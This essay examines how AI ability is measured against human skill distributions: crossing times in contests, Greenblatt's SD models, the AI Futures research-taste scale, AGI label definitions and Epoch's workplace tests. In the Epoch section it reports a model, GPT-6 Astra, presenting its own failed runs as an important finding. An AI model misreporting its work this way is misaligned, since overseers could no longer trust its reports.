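In February 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode placed near the middle of the field in Codeforces contests. OpenAI reported that its o1 model reached the 89th percentile in September 2024 and that o3 reached the 99.8th that December, with a rating of 2727. AI therefore passed the +2SD contestant in the last months of 2024.

When AI passes the best programmers depends on the contest. In July 2025, an OpenAI model came second to Przemysław Dębiak in a ten-hour optimisation final that AtCoder held in Tokyo for 12 leading contestants. In September, another OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the ICPC, the main contest for university teams, while the best human team solved 11. In December, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won a regular AtCoder optimisation contest with about 800 human entrants.

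University teams don't include the best programmers of all ages, so the ICPC result isn't quite a win over the best player. Codeforces ratings offer a more direct comparison. The human record is about 4,000. o3 was rated nearly 1,300 points lower, and by the Elo formula it would have scored about 0.06% against a player with the record rating. Fourteen months later, in February 2026, Google reported a rating of 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reduced the gap to about 550 points and raised the expected score to about 4%. Chess programs gained an average of 43 points a year, according to AI Impacts' figures.

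Progress in forecasting has been steadier. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks models and people for the probability of future events. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. In October 2025 the Institute reported these scores, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions:

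| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.131 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 0.101 |
| Superforecasters | 0.081 |

Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. About twenty AI entries had by then scored better than the median forecast of a sample of the public. GPT-4.5, released just under two years after GPT-4, had closed 60% of the gap between GPT-4's score and the superforecasters'. The Institute projected that models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The superforecasters' score comes from the median of a group's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast, so a model could beat most individual superforecasters well before it beats the group's score.

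| Field | Strong-human mark | Top-human mark | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Master rating, about 1982 | World champion, 1997, or record rating, 2006 | 15 to 24 years |
| Go | 5 dan amateur, 2011 | Lee Sedol, 2016, or Ke Jie, 2017 | 5 to 6 years |
| *Jeopardy!* (television quiz) | Weaker champions, about 2008 | Ken Jennings, 2011 | 2 to 3 years |
| Programming contests | +2SD on Codeforces, late 2024 | Best ICPC team, September 2025 | about 1 year |
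| Virology troubleshooting | 34 of 36 experts, April 2025 | All 36 experts, by April 2026 | up to 1 year |

The rows set different standards for "the best". The best of 36 virologists is much less exceptional than a world chess champion, and even a weak *Jeopardy!* champion is far better than most viewers. Chess and Go have the best upper benchmarks, and AI still passed from the level of good players to that of the best about three or four times as fast in Go as in chess.

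### Projected dates for passing the best

In March 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab projected when models would reach Top Performer, the highest human tier on its single scale of technical and scientific ability. Models had passed Average Human in late 2022, Skilled Generalist in early 2024 and Domain Expert in 2025. The lab extended the trend of the three best models at each date in a straight line, which reaches Top Performer in October 2027 (95% interval: May 2027 to March 2028). On these dates, the last step would take about half of the five years from Average Human to Top Performer, much like the last stretch in chess.

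An interval of ten months looks too narrow, because the Top Performer tier is based on only two scores, from two people. GPT-5 was 1.72 units below that tier in August 2025, so the projection implies a gain of about 0.8 units a year. If the tier were half a unit too high or too low, the projected date would move by seven or eight months. The lab advised caution because the human data are sparse.

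Its four-skill version, from August 2026, gives a separate date for each skill. On abstract puzzles, the best models are projected to match the Domain Expert in spring 2027 and pass the Top Performer around the middle of 2028. On long computer tasks, they would pass the Committee of Domain Experts by mid-2027. The science result already places models above every tier, but it is too doubtful to count as an early crossing. The 95% intervals now extend several years beyond the central dates. The dates also moved by anywhere from a few months to years in the four runs that placed the human tiers differently.

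### Why old crossing times can mislead

Chess programs improved mainly by looking further ahead, and each extra turn multiplied the number of positions they had to examine. Suppose that looking one turn further takes six times as much computing power and adds 200 rating points. Then:

points per year = 200 × log(yearly growth in computing power) / log(6)

If computing power doubles every two years, a program gains about 39 points a year and needs 17 years to cover the 650 points from the +2SD player to the champion. With fourfold growth each year, it gains about 155 points a year and needs four years. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, and better algorithms added to its effect. A forecaster who applied the chess interval to language models would therefore greatly overestimate the time they need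 to pass from good human performers to the best.

New methods can also speed up progress, as they did in Go in 2006 and 2015. AI Impacts acknowledges that past crossing times are less informative if AI improves in a substantially different way, for example by improving itself. It also notes that most of its examples are board games and that general intelligence may behave differently.

Small teams worked on chess or draughts programs, each of which improved at only one game. A single training run can make the same language model better at programming, virology and forecasting, so AI can now pass from the level of good human performers to that of the best in several fields in the same year. That progress won't necessarily be quick in every field. Models get plenty of practice with reliable feedback on contest problems, because a computer can check the answers, but much less on work that takes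 months to judge.

### Champions who train with AI

AI has also made the best players better, so the level a program has to pass can rise. Bilalić and colleagues used a modern chess engine to judge 11.6 million moves by the top 20 players, the top 20 under age 20 and the top 20 over 65, for each year from 1985 to 2021. The best players' moves improved fairly steadily throughout. Juniors improved sharply in the late 1990s, when strong programs and large collections of games became available on home computers. The neural-network engines that followed AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught successor to AlphaGo, had had no significant effect on the best players by 2021.

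The share of moves that matched the engine's choice rose with the strength of the best available engine. The correlation was 0.75 for the top players and 0.18 for the seniors. This is only suggestive, because anything else that improved over those decades, such as access to opponents on the internet, would also correlate with engine strength.

Go provides better evidence of cause and effect. Bilalić and colleagues describe research by Choi and others, who found that the quality of professionals' moves had been fairly stable until a strong free program appeared in 2017. Quality then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players gained the most. Shin and others compared Korean players who had access to such programs with players who were serving in the army and had no access. Only those with access improved significantly.

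In chess, the rise in the human rating record hardly affects the date when programs overtook the best players. Carlsen's record of 2882, set in 2014, is 31 points above Kasparov's, and chess programs gain that much in less than a year at their average rate of progress. Ratings don't always show a general improvement, however. If all the leading players learn equally from the same engines, their ratings stay the same even though they play better chess.

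## Using human differences to measure ability beyond the best human

Percentiles can't rank systems that beat everyone in the sample, so forecasters who want to estimate what such systems could do need another measure of ability. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) predicts when AI will take over AI research but not how fast progress would be afterwards, because it doesn't treat research judgment as a separate skill. To predict that speed, a forecaster has to estimate how much better than the best living researcher an AI system might be, and how much more work it would get done.

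Forecasters often measure AI ability in units based on differences between people because they have some idea of what those differences lead to. A laboratory director can guess how much more the best researcher achieves than an average one, but has little basis for guessing what ten more points on a benchmark would add. An alternative is to count extra workers, as the forecasters Davidson and Houlden did when they converted improvements in AI into an equivalent number of additional researchers working in parallel. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting group's computer model of AI progress, calls this a much less natural unit than the quality of research judgment. It is hard to say how many average mathematicians are equivalent to one who proves a theorem that none of them could.

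### Counting past first place

In June 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated how much AI systems would gain from each tenfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The estimate covers the period after AI has taken over AI research, when a company would achieve six such increases in a year, by Greenblatt's median guess. Each increase would allow three times as many copies of the system to run at 1.25 times the speed, and would make each copy better at its work.

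Greenblatt measures that last improvement in two ways. In the rank model, a tenfold rise in effective compute improves a system's rank among human professionals 20-fold, for example from 2,000th best software engineer to 100th. The scale extends beyond the best human by imagining more Earths, each with its own engineers, so a system ten times better than first place is as good as the best engineer from ten Earths. The SD model assumes that skill in the profession is normally distributed, and a tenfold rise in effective compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations.

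The table applies both models to a system that starts level with the +2SD member of a profession of two million people.

| Rise in effective compute | Rank model | SD model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45,500th | +2.0 SD, 45,500th |
| 10 times | 2,275th | +3.2 SD, 1,374th |
| 100 times | 114th | +4.4 SD, 11th |
| 1,000 times | 6th | +5.6 SD, best of 47 Earths |
| 10,000 times | Best of 3.5 Earths | +6.8 SD, best of about 96,000 Earths |
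| 100,000 times | Best of 70 Earths | +8.0 SD, best of about 800 million Earths |

The models diverge because each extra SD on a normal curve is rarer than the one before. Going from +2 to +3 SD cuts the number of people who are better by a factor of 17, while going from +6 to +7 SD cuts it by a factor of about 770. If c is the number of tenfold rises and a is a constant, the share of people who are better than the system is roughly:

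rank model: 10^(−a × c)

SD model: 10^(−(a × c)²)

Greenblatt prefers the SD model overall but expects the rank model to be more accurate near the top of the human range, where AI has historically improved by less than 1.2 SD per tenfold rise. Above the best human, he thinks the rank model predicts progress that is too slow. In Go, for example, he thinks the best program that anyone could train today with 10²⁵ operations might be three to eight tenfold rises above the point where programs first beat the best player. He expects it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

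The rank model gives 8,000 Earths for three tenfold rises and about 26 billion for eight. The example is therefore evidence against the model only if the true number of rises is six or fewer, and nobody can hold the match needed to find out.

The choice of model makes a large difference over six tenfold rises. Greenblatt starts with a system about half an SD below the best AI researcher and ends with one about 6 SD above the best, or 11 SD above the median. On a normal curve, finding a person that good would take more than 10²¹ Earths. The rank model puts the same system at the level of the best researcher from about ten million Earths.

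### Where 1.2 SD comes from

Greenblatt's main evidence is a comparison of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's exam results, with each model's percentile converted to a z-score. GPT-4 scored 0.5 SD higher on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 SD higher on two parts of the GRE (an admissions test for graduate schools), 1.2 SD higher on the LSAT (for law schools) and 1.9 SD higher on a calculus exam. He estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5. An average gain of about one SD is therefore 0.7 to 1 SD per tenfold increase in effective compute.

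The result depends on which exams are included. By Martínez's figures for first-time candidates, the gain on the bar exam would have been about 2.4 standard deviations, from the 2nd percentile to the 62nd.

A second comparison uses OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3. On both Codeforces and AIME, an American mathematics contest, o1 was about one SD better than o1-preview, and o3 was about one SD better than o1. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt thinks the step from o1-preview to o1 was similar. A reader objected that the tenfold figure counts only reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for solving them. If o3 used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for its earlier training on text, its total was less than twice o1's, and a tenfold rise in total compute would bring nearly 4 SD of improvement. Greenblatt replied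 that one SD per tenfold increase was probably only a mild underestimate, because reinforcement learning drives most of the improvement on this kind of problem.

Two rougher comparisons also give higher numbers. In people, a brain one SD larger has about 12% more volume and goes with an IQ about 0.3 SD higher. Making a brain ten times as large would take about 20 such increases, which corresponds to 6 SD of IQ. If a tenfold increase in training compute makes a model only about three times as large, with the rest used to train on more data, the figure falls to 3 SD. This extrapolates from differences of 12% to one of 900%, and people with larger brains may also be younger or healthier, which would raise their IQ regardless of brain size.

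The other comparison is with AlphaGo Zero, the version of DeepMind's Go program that learned without human games. Greenblatt estimates from a published graph that it rose from the level of about the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of its training. That is a gain of 1.9 SD for less than three times the compute, or about 4 SD per tenfold increase. He doubts the figure because progress within one training run can look misleadingly fast.

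His estimate of 1.2 SD is therefore a judgment, adjusted up a little from about 1 SD, with what he calls "huge error bars". Greenblatt has since said that a company might get 1.3 or 1.4 SD if it put all its effort into ability and none into more copies or higher speed.

He also reaches a similar total without using compute. Suppose AI takes two years to get from the level of a median employee of an AI company, at perhaps +1.5 SD in the wider field, to that of the best few, at +4.5 SD. That is a gain of 3 SD in two years, so five years at the same rate would add 7.5 SD, close to the compute estimate of 7.2 SD. The agreement is weak support, because all the inputs are the same person's guesses. If AI was already speeding up research during those two years, a forecaster also has to allow for that to avoid counting the speed-up twice.

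### Learning from the gap between +2SD and the best

Knowing that a system is an estimated 6 SD above the best human isn't enough to judge how much more it would achieve. Greenblatt suggests extrapolating from the gap between someone at +2 SD and the best person in the same field. In a field of two million people, this gap is about 3 SD, so the system would be two such gaps above the best person.

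Suppose the best researcher gets four times as much out of the same computers as the +2SD researcher. If each further gap of the same number of SDs also multiplied output by four, an AI system two gaps above the best researcher would be 16 times as productive as that researcher. Now suppose the +2SD radiologist reads 98% of X-rays correctly and the best radiologist 99%. Even a perfect system would beat the best radiologist by only one percentage point, however many SDs ahead it was.

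The method uses a comparison that researchers can carry out, at least in fields with good records. Forecasters can use it to identify tasks that leave little room for improvement beyond the best humans. It is less reliable when the gap is large, as Greenblatt believes it is in AI research. He says that 6 SD is more than the entire range of human variation, and that returns could shrink sharply just beyond the best human even if they show no sign of shrinking below that level.

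### The AI Futures Model and research taste

The AI Futures Model builds human differences into its equations. It simulates a company in which AI first takes over coding and then "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The model measures taste by how much value a researcher gets from each experiment.

The model assumes that research taste is lognormally distributed, which means that its logarithm follows a normal curve. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and the researcher at the 99.9th percentile, or +3.1 SD, has a taste of 3.7. For a researcher or AI system with a z-score of z:

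taste = 3.7^(z / 3.1)

Each SD therefore multiplies taste by about 1.5. At +9 SD the formula gives about 45 times the median, or 51 times if the 99.9th percentile is rounded to +3 SD.

A position of +9 SD matters because one of the model's milestones falls almost exactly there.

| Milestone | Definition | Position if the best researcher is at +3.1 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Has the research taste of the company's best researcher and can automate all coding | +3.1 SD, taste 3.7 |
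| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Leads the best researcher by twice as much as the best leads the median | +9.3 SD, taste 51 |

AI Futures Project defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one whose lead over the best human researcher is twice the best human's lead over the median. It measures both leads in standard deviations (SDs), so the AI has three times the best human's z-score. Because no human can match such a system, the group imagines drawing researchers from an unlimited number of parallel Earths, finds the percentage that the system outperforms, and converts it to SDs with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. The group's April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had already used the doubled gap for its superintelligent researcher.

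The definition of artificial superintelligence applies the same rule to virtually all mental work, but the size of a profession could change the threshold. The best of 100 people is at about +2.5 SD, which would put superintelligence at +7.5 SD, while the best of two million is at +5 SD, which would put it at +15 SD. To avoid this variation, the developers replace the median professional with the median person in an imaginary profession made up of everyone who took the SAT and then trained for the job. This keeps the population the same across tasks, but nobody has measured this population.

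The developers estimated how fast AI's research taste improves from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various measures. In their median case, taste doubles about once per four doublings of effective compute. A tenfold increase in effective compute therefore multiplies taste by about 1.8, which is equivalent to 1.35 SD. This is close to Greenblatt's 1.2 SD, but the two estimates aren't independent because both draw on how AI has improved relative to people.

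Two features of the model limit this growth. First, improvements to AI software get harder to find as the software gets better. In the median case, better taste alone doesn't make up for this, so each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster instead. Second, the model caps research taste, and the 45-fold figure for +9 SD comes from the formula before this cap applies.

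### Changes to the model in 2026

The developers have revised the model several times. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives new values for research taste, partly because of early results from a test by P-Zero Research. The last column of the table applies the formula to these values without the ceiling.

| Forecaster | Taste of a top researcher (median = 1) | Rate at which AI taste improves | Taste at +9 SD |
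|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 3.7 | 2.1 | 45 |
| Lifland, August | 4 | 2.3 | 56 |
| Halstead, August | 4.35 | 2.69 | 71 |
| Kokotajlo, August | 4 | 3 | 56 |

Small disagreements about human ability grow when the estimates are extrapolated to AI. Halstead's estimate of the top researcher's ability is 18% higher than Lifland's earlier one, but Halstead's estimate for a +9 SD system is nearly 60% higher. The August version also added a simulation of the time needed to train each new model, which slowed the progress it predicts after AI takes over research.

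In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the model had underestimated the pace of AI progress. They read METR's assessment of Anthropic as showing that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even the most aggressive version of the model, less than three months old, had given this less than a 4% chance. In the simulations that matched METR's figure, AI research taste in September 2026 was typically at the level of a median researcher. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

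They couldn't establish which part of the model was wrong, and the error could be in how it treats coding. The failed forecast therefore doesn't refute the taste scale, but the scale hasn't yet passed a test.

### A unit based on computing power

P-Zero's test, *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), measures ability as a multiplier on computing power instead of in SDs. An AI researcher plans a series of experiments on an open-ended problem, and a separate coding agent carries them out, so that coding skill doesn't affect the result. A system that reaches the same score as a human expert using half as much computing power for its experiments has a multiplier of 2. The test covers eight problems, and the human standard for each is the best attempt by any expert who tried it.

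Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This number has a direct meaning even above the level of the best expert, because the system actually reached the score with less computing power. Interpreting it doesn't require imagining a human population larger than Earth's.

Sherburn recruited 24 experts, an average of three per problem, and the best of three is typically at about the 75th percentile of such experts. If a multiplier of 2.3 over that level also meant 2.3 times the research taste, the AI Futures formula would put Opus 5.5 at about +2.6 SD, with an interval from +1.0 SD (a good researcher) to +4.2 SD (someone better than the best in a company of thousands). The November simulations that matched METR's figure had put AI at about the median. The two scales may measure different things, since TasteVal's problems are set in advance and so don't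 test the choice of what to work on.

Even when progress isn't measured in SDs, the choice of unit affects how fast it appears to be. Sherburn found that the multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The models' final scores on the same problems showed no similar acceleration.

### The far end of the normal curve

Both Greenblatt's SD model and the AI Futures Model assume that the normal curve holds far beyond any group researchers have tested. The best of all eight billion people would be at about +6.4 SD, so no data can confirm the curve at +9 or +11. The curve already fits some existing data badly, such as the top chess ratings.

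Greenblatt accepts that people can't vary without limit. He guesses that human biology, without aggressive genetic engineering, allows no one beyond about +7 to +9 SD. An AI system at +11 SD would then be better than the best person from any number of Earths. He replies that we should understand the SD model as extending whatever underlying quantity makes people differ, even to values that no person could have.

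This changes what an SD means. A reader of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of running speed, with an average of 5 metres per second and an SD of 1. Someone 9 SD above average runs at 14 metres per second, and each further SD adds one metre per second. A car at 30 metres per second is then 25 SD above the average runner, regardless of how many people could run that fast.

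Fixed steps work for running because speed has its own unit. Research ability has no such unit, so forecasters build a scale from people's ranks and then extend it past the highest rank. If skill is not actually normally distributed, the two interpretations of "+9 SD" describe systems of different ability, and measuring people can't show which one a forecaster means.

### What one more SD is worth

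The figure of 45 times the median also requires every SD to multiply taste by the same factor. The developers have some evidence for this from a survey of 12 people. They compared the gain in taste per SD between the 90th percentile and the top with the gain per SD between the median and the top. A ratio of 1 would mean that the gain per SD is the same near the top as over the whole upper half. The median ratio was 1.01 if the answers described a group of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 if they described a group of 100.

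The survey responses are opinions about colleagues, and they cover no ability above the best researcher's. If each SD beyond +3.1 multiplied taste by 1.2 instead of 1.5, a system at +9 SD would have about 11 times the median researcher's taste. If the factor were 2, it would have about 220 times. All three factors are consistent with the survey.

The model may also undervalue the best researchers it does include. It treats a company's research taste as the average of its researchers' taste, so one researcher in a thousand with a taste of 3.7 raises the company's taste by less than 0.3%. A critic pointed out that such people also set the direction for everyone else. The developers agreed that a plain average was a simplification and said they had meant to replace it but ran out of time.

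The critic also doubted that anyone could know whether a researcher at +9 SD would have ideas 50 times better than the median researcher's. The developers replied that the formula is a good approximation around the human range, and that the ceiling makes growth slower than the formula implies. This is a fair defence of the formula at +3 SD but not much help at +9 SD, where the result depends on a ceiling that nobody has observed.

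Greenblatt's estimate also mixes units, because the exams measure skill in SDs among applicants while the forecast is in SDs among professionals. If working mathematicians varied half as much in mathematical skill as people who take the SAT, one SD on the exam would be two SDs in the profession. Greenblatt acknowledges the mismatch but thinks it matters less than the other sources of error.

### Different causes of ability

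People differ in skill because of their genes, health, education and practice, while AI systems improve because developers give them more computing power, more data and better algorithms. A scale based on human differences is useful for AI only if both sets of causes affect roughly the same mixture of skills.

Estimates from brain size imply a gain of at least 2 SD per tenfold rise, and perhaps as many as 6, while language models have gained about 1. This suggests that a tenfold rise doesn't yet have the same effect in language models as in humans. Greenblatt expects AI to move closer to the human curve as it becomes more capable, though this is a guess about future systems. If he is right, progress above the best human would be faster than his central estimate.

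Models' skills are also uneven on tests of research taste. Opus 5.5 beat the best experts on TasteVal. However, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), models wrote research proposals from literature available in 2025. The proposals matched the broad directions that researchers took in 2026 but not their concrete approaches.

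The last two tests couldn't detect better taste than the best human's, because they score systems on how well they agree with people. A system with better taste than the researchers would sometimes disagree with them and lose points.

Greenblatt expects this unevenness, writing that AI may be radically superhuman at parts of a job by the time it matches the top experts at the whole job. If human differences turn out to be an unnatural scale, he would extrapolate any other measure that rises smoothly through the human range and beyond. TasteVal's multiplier could be such a measure, though it covers only eight problems so far.

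### Room above the best human

A further SD adds little to performance if people have almost reached a task's best possible result. Another reader of Astral Codex Ten argues that Elo ratings must level off because there is a near-optimal way to play chess. With the SD of 225 points from the 2025 rating list, a player 6 SD above Carlsen would be rated about 4190. The best engines are rated well below that on their own scale, and a player that strong may not be possible.

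Research has no known equivalent of perfect play, and by one argument, returns to ability could even increase above the best human. People have already found most of the ideas that are easy for people. The first system to surpass them all could find ideas that are easy for it but that no person could reach, whereas the second-best researcher in a field has to compete with the best for the same discoveries. If so, the gap between the tenth-best researcher and the best should matter more than its size in SDs suggests. The 12-person survey found little sign of this, but it compared the top with the 90th percentile, so it would probably have missed an advantage that only the very best person has.

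## How the comparisons are reported and what they support

Most reports on AI describe a system with a label such as "expert-level", "superhuman" or AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of the mental work people do) rather than a z-score. Some writers define the label by a percentile, so readers can place it on the distribution of human skill. Others name a kind of person, and readers have to work out how good that person is.

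### Labels defined by a percentile

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the best-known set of definitions in *Levels of AGI* (2023). At the lowest level, "Emerging", a system is about as good as an unskilled person. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists the next three thresholds as the 50th percentile of skilled adults for "Competent", the 90th for "Expert" and the 99th for "Virtuoso". A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

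"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question. If the skill is writing in English, Morris and colleagues would count only adults who are literate and fluent in English.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, also uses the 90th percentile. It defines AGI as a commercial system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of each occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

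The table places these thresholds in a profession of two million people whose skill follows a normal curve.

| Label | Percentile | z-score | Professionals who are better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 50 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Expert, and the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | 90 | +1.28 | 200,000 |
| +2SD professional | 97.7 | +2 | 45,500 |
| Virtuoso | 99 | +2.33 | 20,000 |
| Superhuman | above everyone | about +5 or more | 0 |

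The +2SD professional is therefore between "Expert" and "Virtuoso". A system that has just reached "Expert" still has to outperform another 154,500 people to match that professional.

The +2SD adult is much lower on this scale. If 5% of adults have a skill, a "Competent" system outperforms 97.5% of all adults, which is almost exactly the +2SD level. A writer could therefore correctly describe the same system as competent or as about two standard deviations above the average adult.

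The "Virtuoso" label covers a very wide range. The 2024 paper's version of the table gives Deep Blue and AlphaGo as examples. On the 2025 chess rating list, about 2,000 people were above the 99th percentile, so a program as good as the 2,000th-best player would get the same label as Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov.

The names of the levels also vary. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) calls the 99th-percentile level "Exceptional". Morris and colleagues also have a separate scale for how independently a system works. *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) lists its levels as tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. Because "expert" on that scale describes independence, a system at that level may not perform at the 90th percentile on any task.

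### How many tasks a label covers

The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates are late for a threshold of only +1.28 SD, but the system has to reach it in every occupation.

Suppose there are 500 such occupations, and an AI system's z-scores across them average +3 with an SD of 1. By the formula for the expected maximum, which by symmetry also applies to the minimum, the lowest of 500 scores is typically about 3 SD below the average, so the system would be no better than the median professional in its worst occupation. It would need an average of about +4.3 to reach the 90th percentile in all 500.

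A footnote to the survey describes AGI differently, as a commercial system that outperforms the best human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This raises the threshold from the 200,000th-best professional to the best but lets the system fail at some tasks, so either definition could turn out to be harder to meet.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses a far easier standard: "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. Taken literally, this requires only scoring just over the 50th percentile of experts on just over half of the tasks. Mollick judged in November that Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" met this standard. The survey's experts and Mollick may disagree much less about AI than their dates suggest.

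*A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI systems with "a well-educated adult", a description that doesn't correspond to a fixed percentile. If the best-educated third of adults outscored everyone else, the median member of that third would be at the 83rd percentile, or just under one standard deviation above the mean. The real figure is lower because many people with little schooling would outscore some graduates.

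### Entry-level researchers and mid-career engineers

AI companies publish safety frameworks that state how capable a model can become before it needs stronger safeguards. Many of the thresholds refer to a kind of employee. In the spring 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model reached one threshold if it could fully automate the work of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reached the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement if it was as useful as giving each OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". One version of the "Critical" threshold was a superhuman research scientist. Companies revise these documents, so anyone who cites a threshold should also give its date.

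An entry-level researcher at Anthropic is near the bottom of the company's skill range but probably well above the middle of the field. If the company hired only from the top 5% of machine-learning researchers, even its weakest would be more than 1.6 standard deviations above the field's mean. New researchers may not have reached that level yet, and the policy's wording leaves their position unclear. "Fully automate" also makes the threshold stricter than a percentile would, because a system that excelled at nine tenths of the job but failed at the rest wouldn't meet it.

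The "highly performant" engineer might be at the 75th percentile of mid-career engineers or the 90th, which is +0.7 or +1.3 SD. But OpenAI's wording concerns the model's effect on the company. A weaker assistant that worked a hundred times as fast could have the same effect, so a model could cross this threshold even if it were less skilled than the median engineer.

Converting either threshold into a z-score requires further assumptions. Both are far above the level of an adult at +2SD, who has never done machine-learning research.

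### Experts who still have jobs

One reader objected to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's "Domain Expert" tier because experts still have jobs. The reader also thought the tier names hid the real finding, that AI could do increasingly complex tasks. The lab defended the tier by saying that real experts had scored lower than AI on the same tests. It had already warned that benchmarks deliberately leave out ambiguity, social context, judgment under uncertainty and long work with many revisions.

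The reply is a good defence of the measurement, but not of the name "Domain Expert". That name describes a person, and the tests did not cover most of what such a person is paid to do.

Even a job whose parts can all be tested can be hard to automate. Suppose a piece of work has to meet 20 requirements, and a system meets each one 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, only 36% of its work will meet all 20. If it meets each requirement 99% of the time, 82% will. A small improvement in the parts can therefore more than double the share of work that nobody has to correct. An employer may see little benefit from a system for years before the benefit grows sharply within months.

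In 2025, a model could score far higher on tests than on freelance work. A reader of Epoch AI's newsletter noted that GPT-5 scored about 57% on a broad set of tests of mental ability but completed only 1.7% of the 240 freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to an acceptable standard. Models have improved a lot since then.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on the work of its own staff. For the October 2026 round (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

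Graders then checked the work against the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average. Epoch would be content to hand the task over to a model that met all of them.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported the same result in November for six models. None met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results.

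A model can therefore lead on benchmarks and still fall short at work. In October, the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that required judgment. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment that gave other models too little room to answer, so 22% of runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

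Hong and colleagues warn that 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, since the models may have met the easier requirements. Every piece of work the models produced would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

A score of 65% isn't a percentile. To turn it into one, Epoch would have to grade many people's first attempts in the same way, and some of its own employees might score below 100%. Epoch's staff are also probably well above average among people who do this kind of work, so a model could fail to meet their standard and still do better than most office workers would on the same tasks.

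The choice of tasks also holds the scores down. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the average could stay well below 100% while AI takes over more of the work.

### Testing people and AI together

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers rely too much on contests between people and machines. Researchers usually consider a problem solved once an AI system working alone beats the human baseline. Kulveit and colleagues say that developers then aim at that target and build systems that replace workers instead of making them more productive. They would rather ask how much better a person does with the system than without it.

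Kulveit and colleagues also argue that testing an AI alone misses useful abilities. Most benchmarks reward a confident answer, so a model gains nothing by asking a clarifying question or admitting doubt. They cite Bansal and others, who found that the most accurate AI isn't always the best teammate, because people may be unable to tell when to trust it. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon already measure a person and an AI together, and Kulveit and colleagues think that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate that danger.

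Their proposed first experiment would use real problems from open-source software projects. Some participants would work alone and others with an AI, either side by side or by taking turns, and the AI would also work alone. Suppose people alone solve 40% of the problems, the AI alone 70%, and the two together 75%. Adding the AI raises the people's result by 35 points, but adding people raises the AI's by only 5. An employer who already has programmers will care most about the 35-point gain, while one deciding whether to hire any will look at the 5-point gain.

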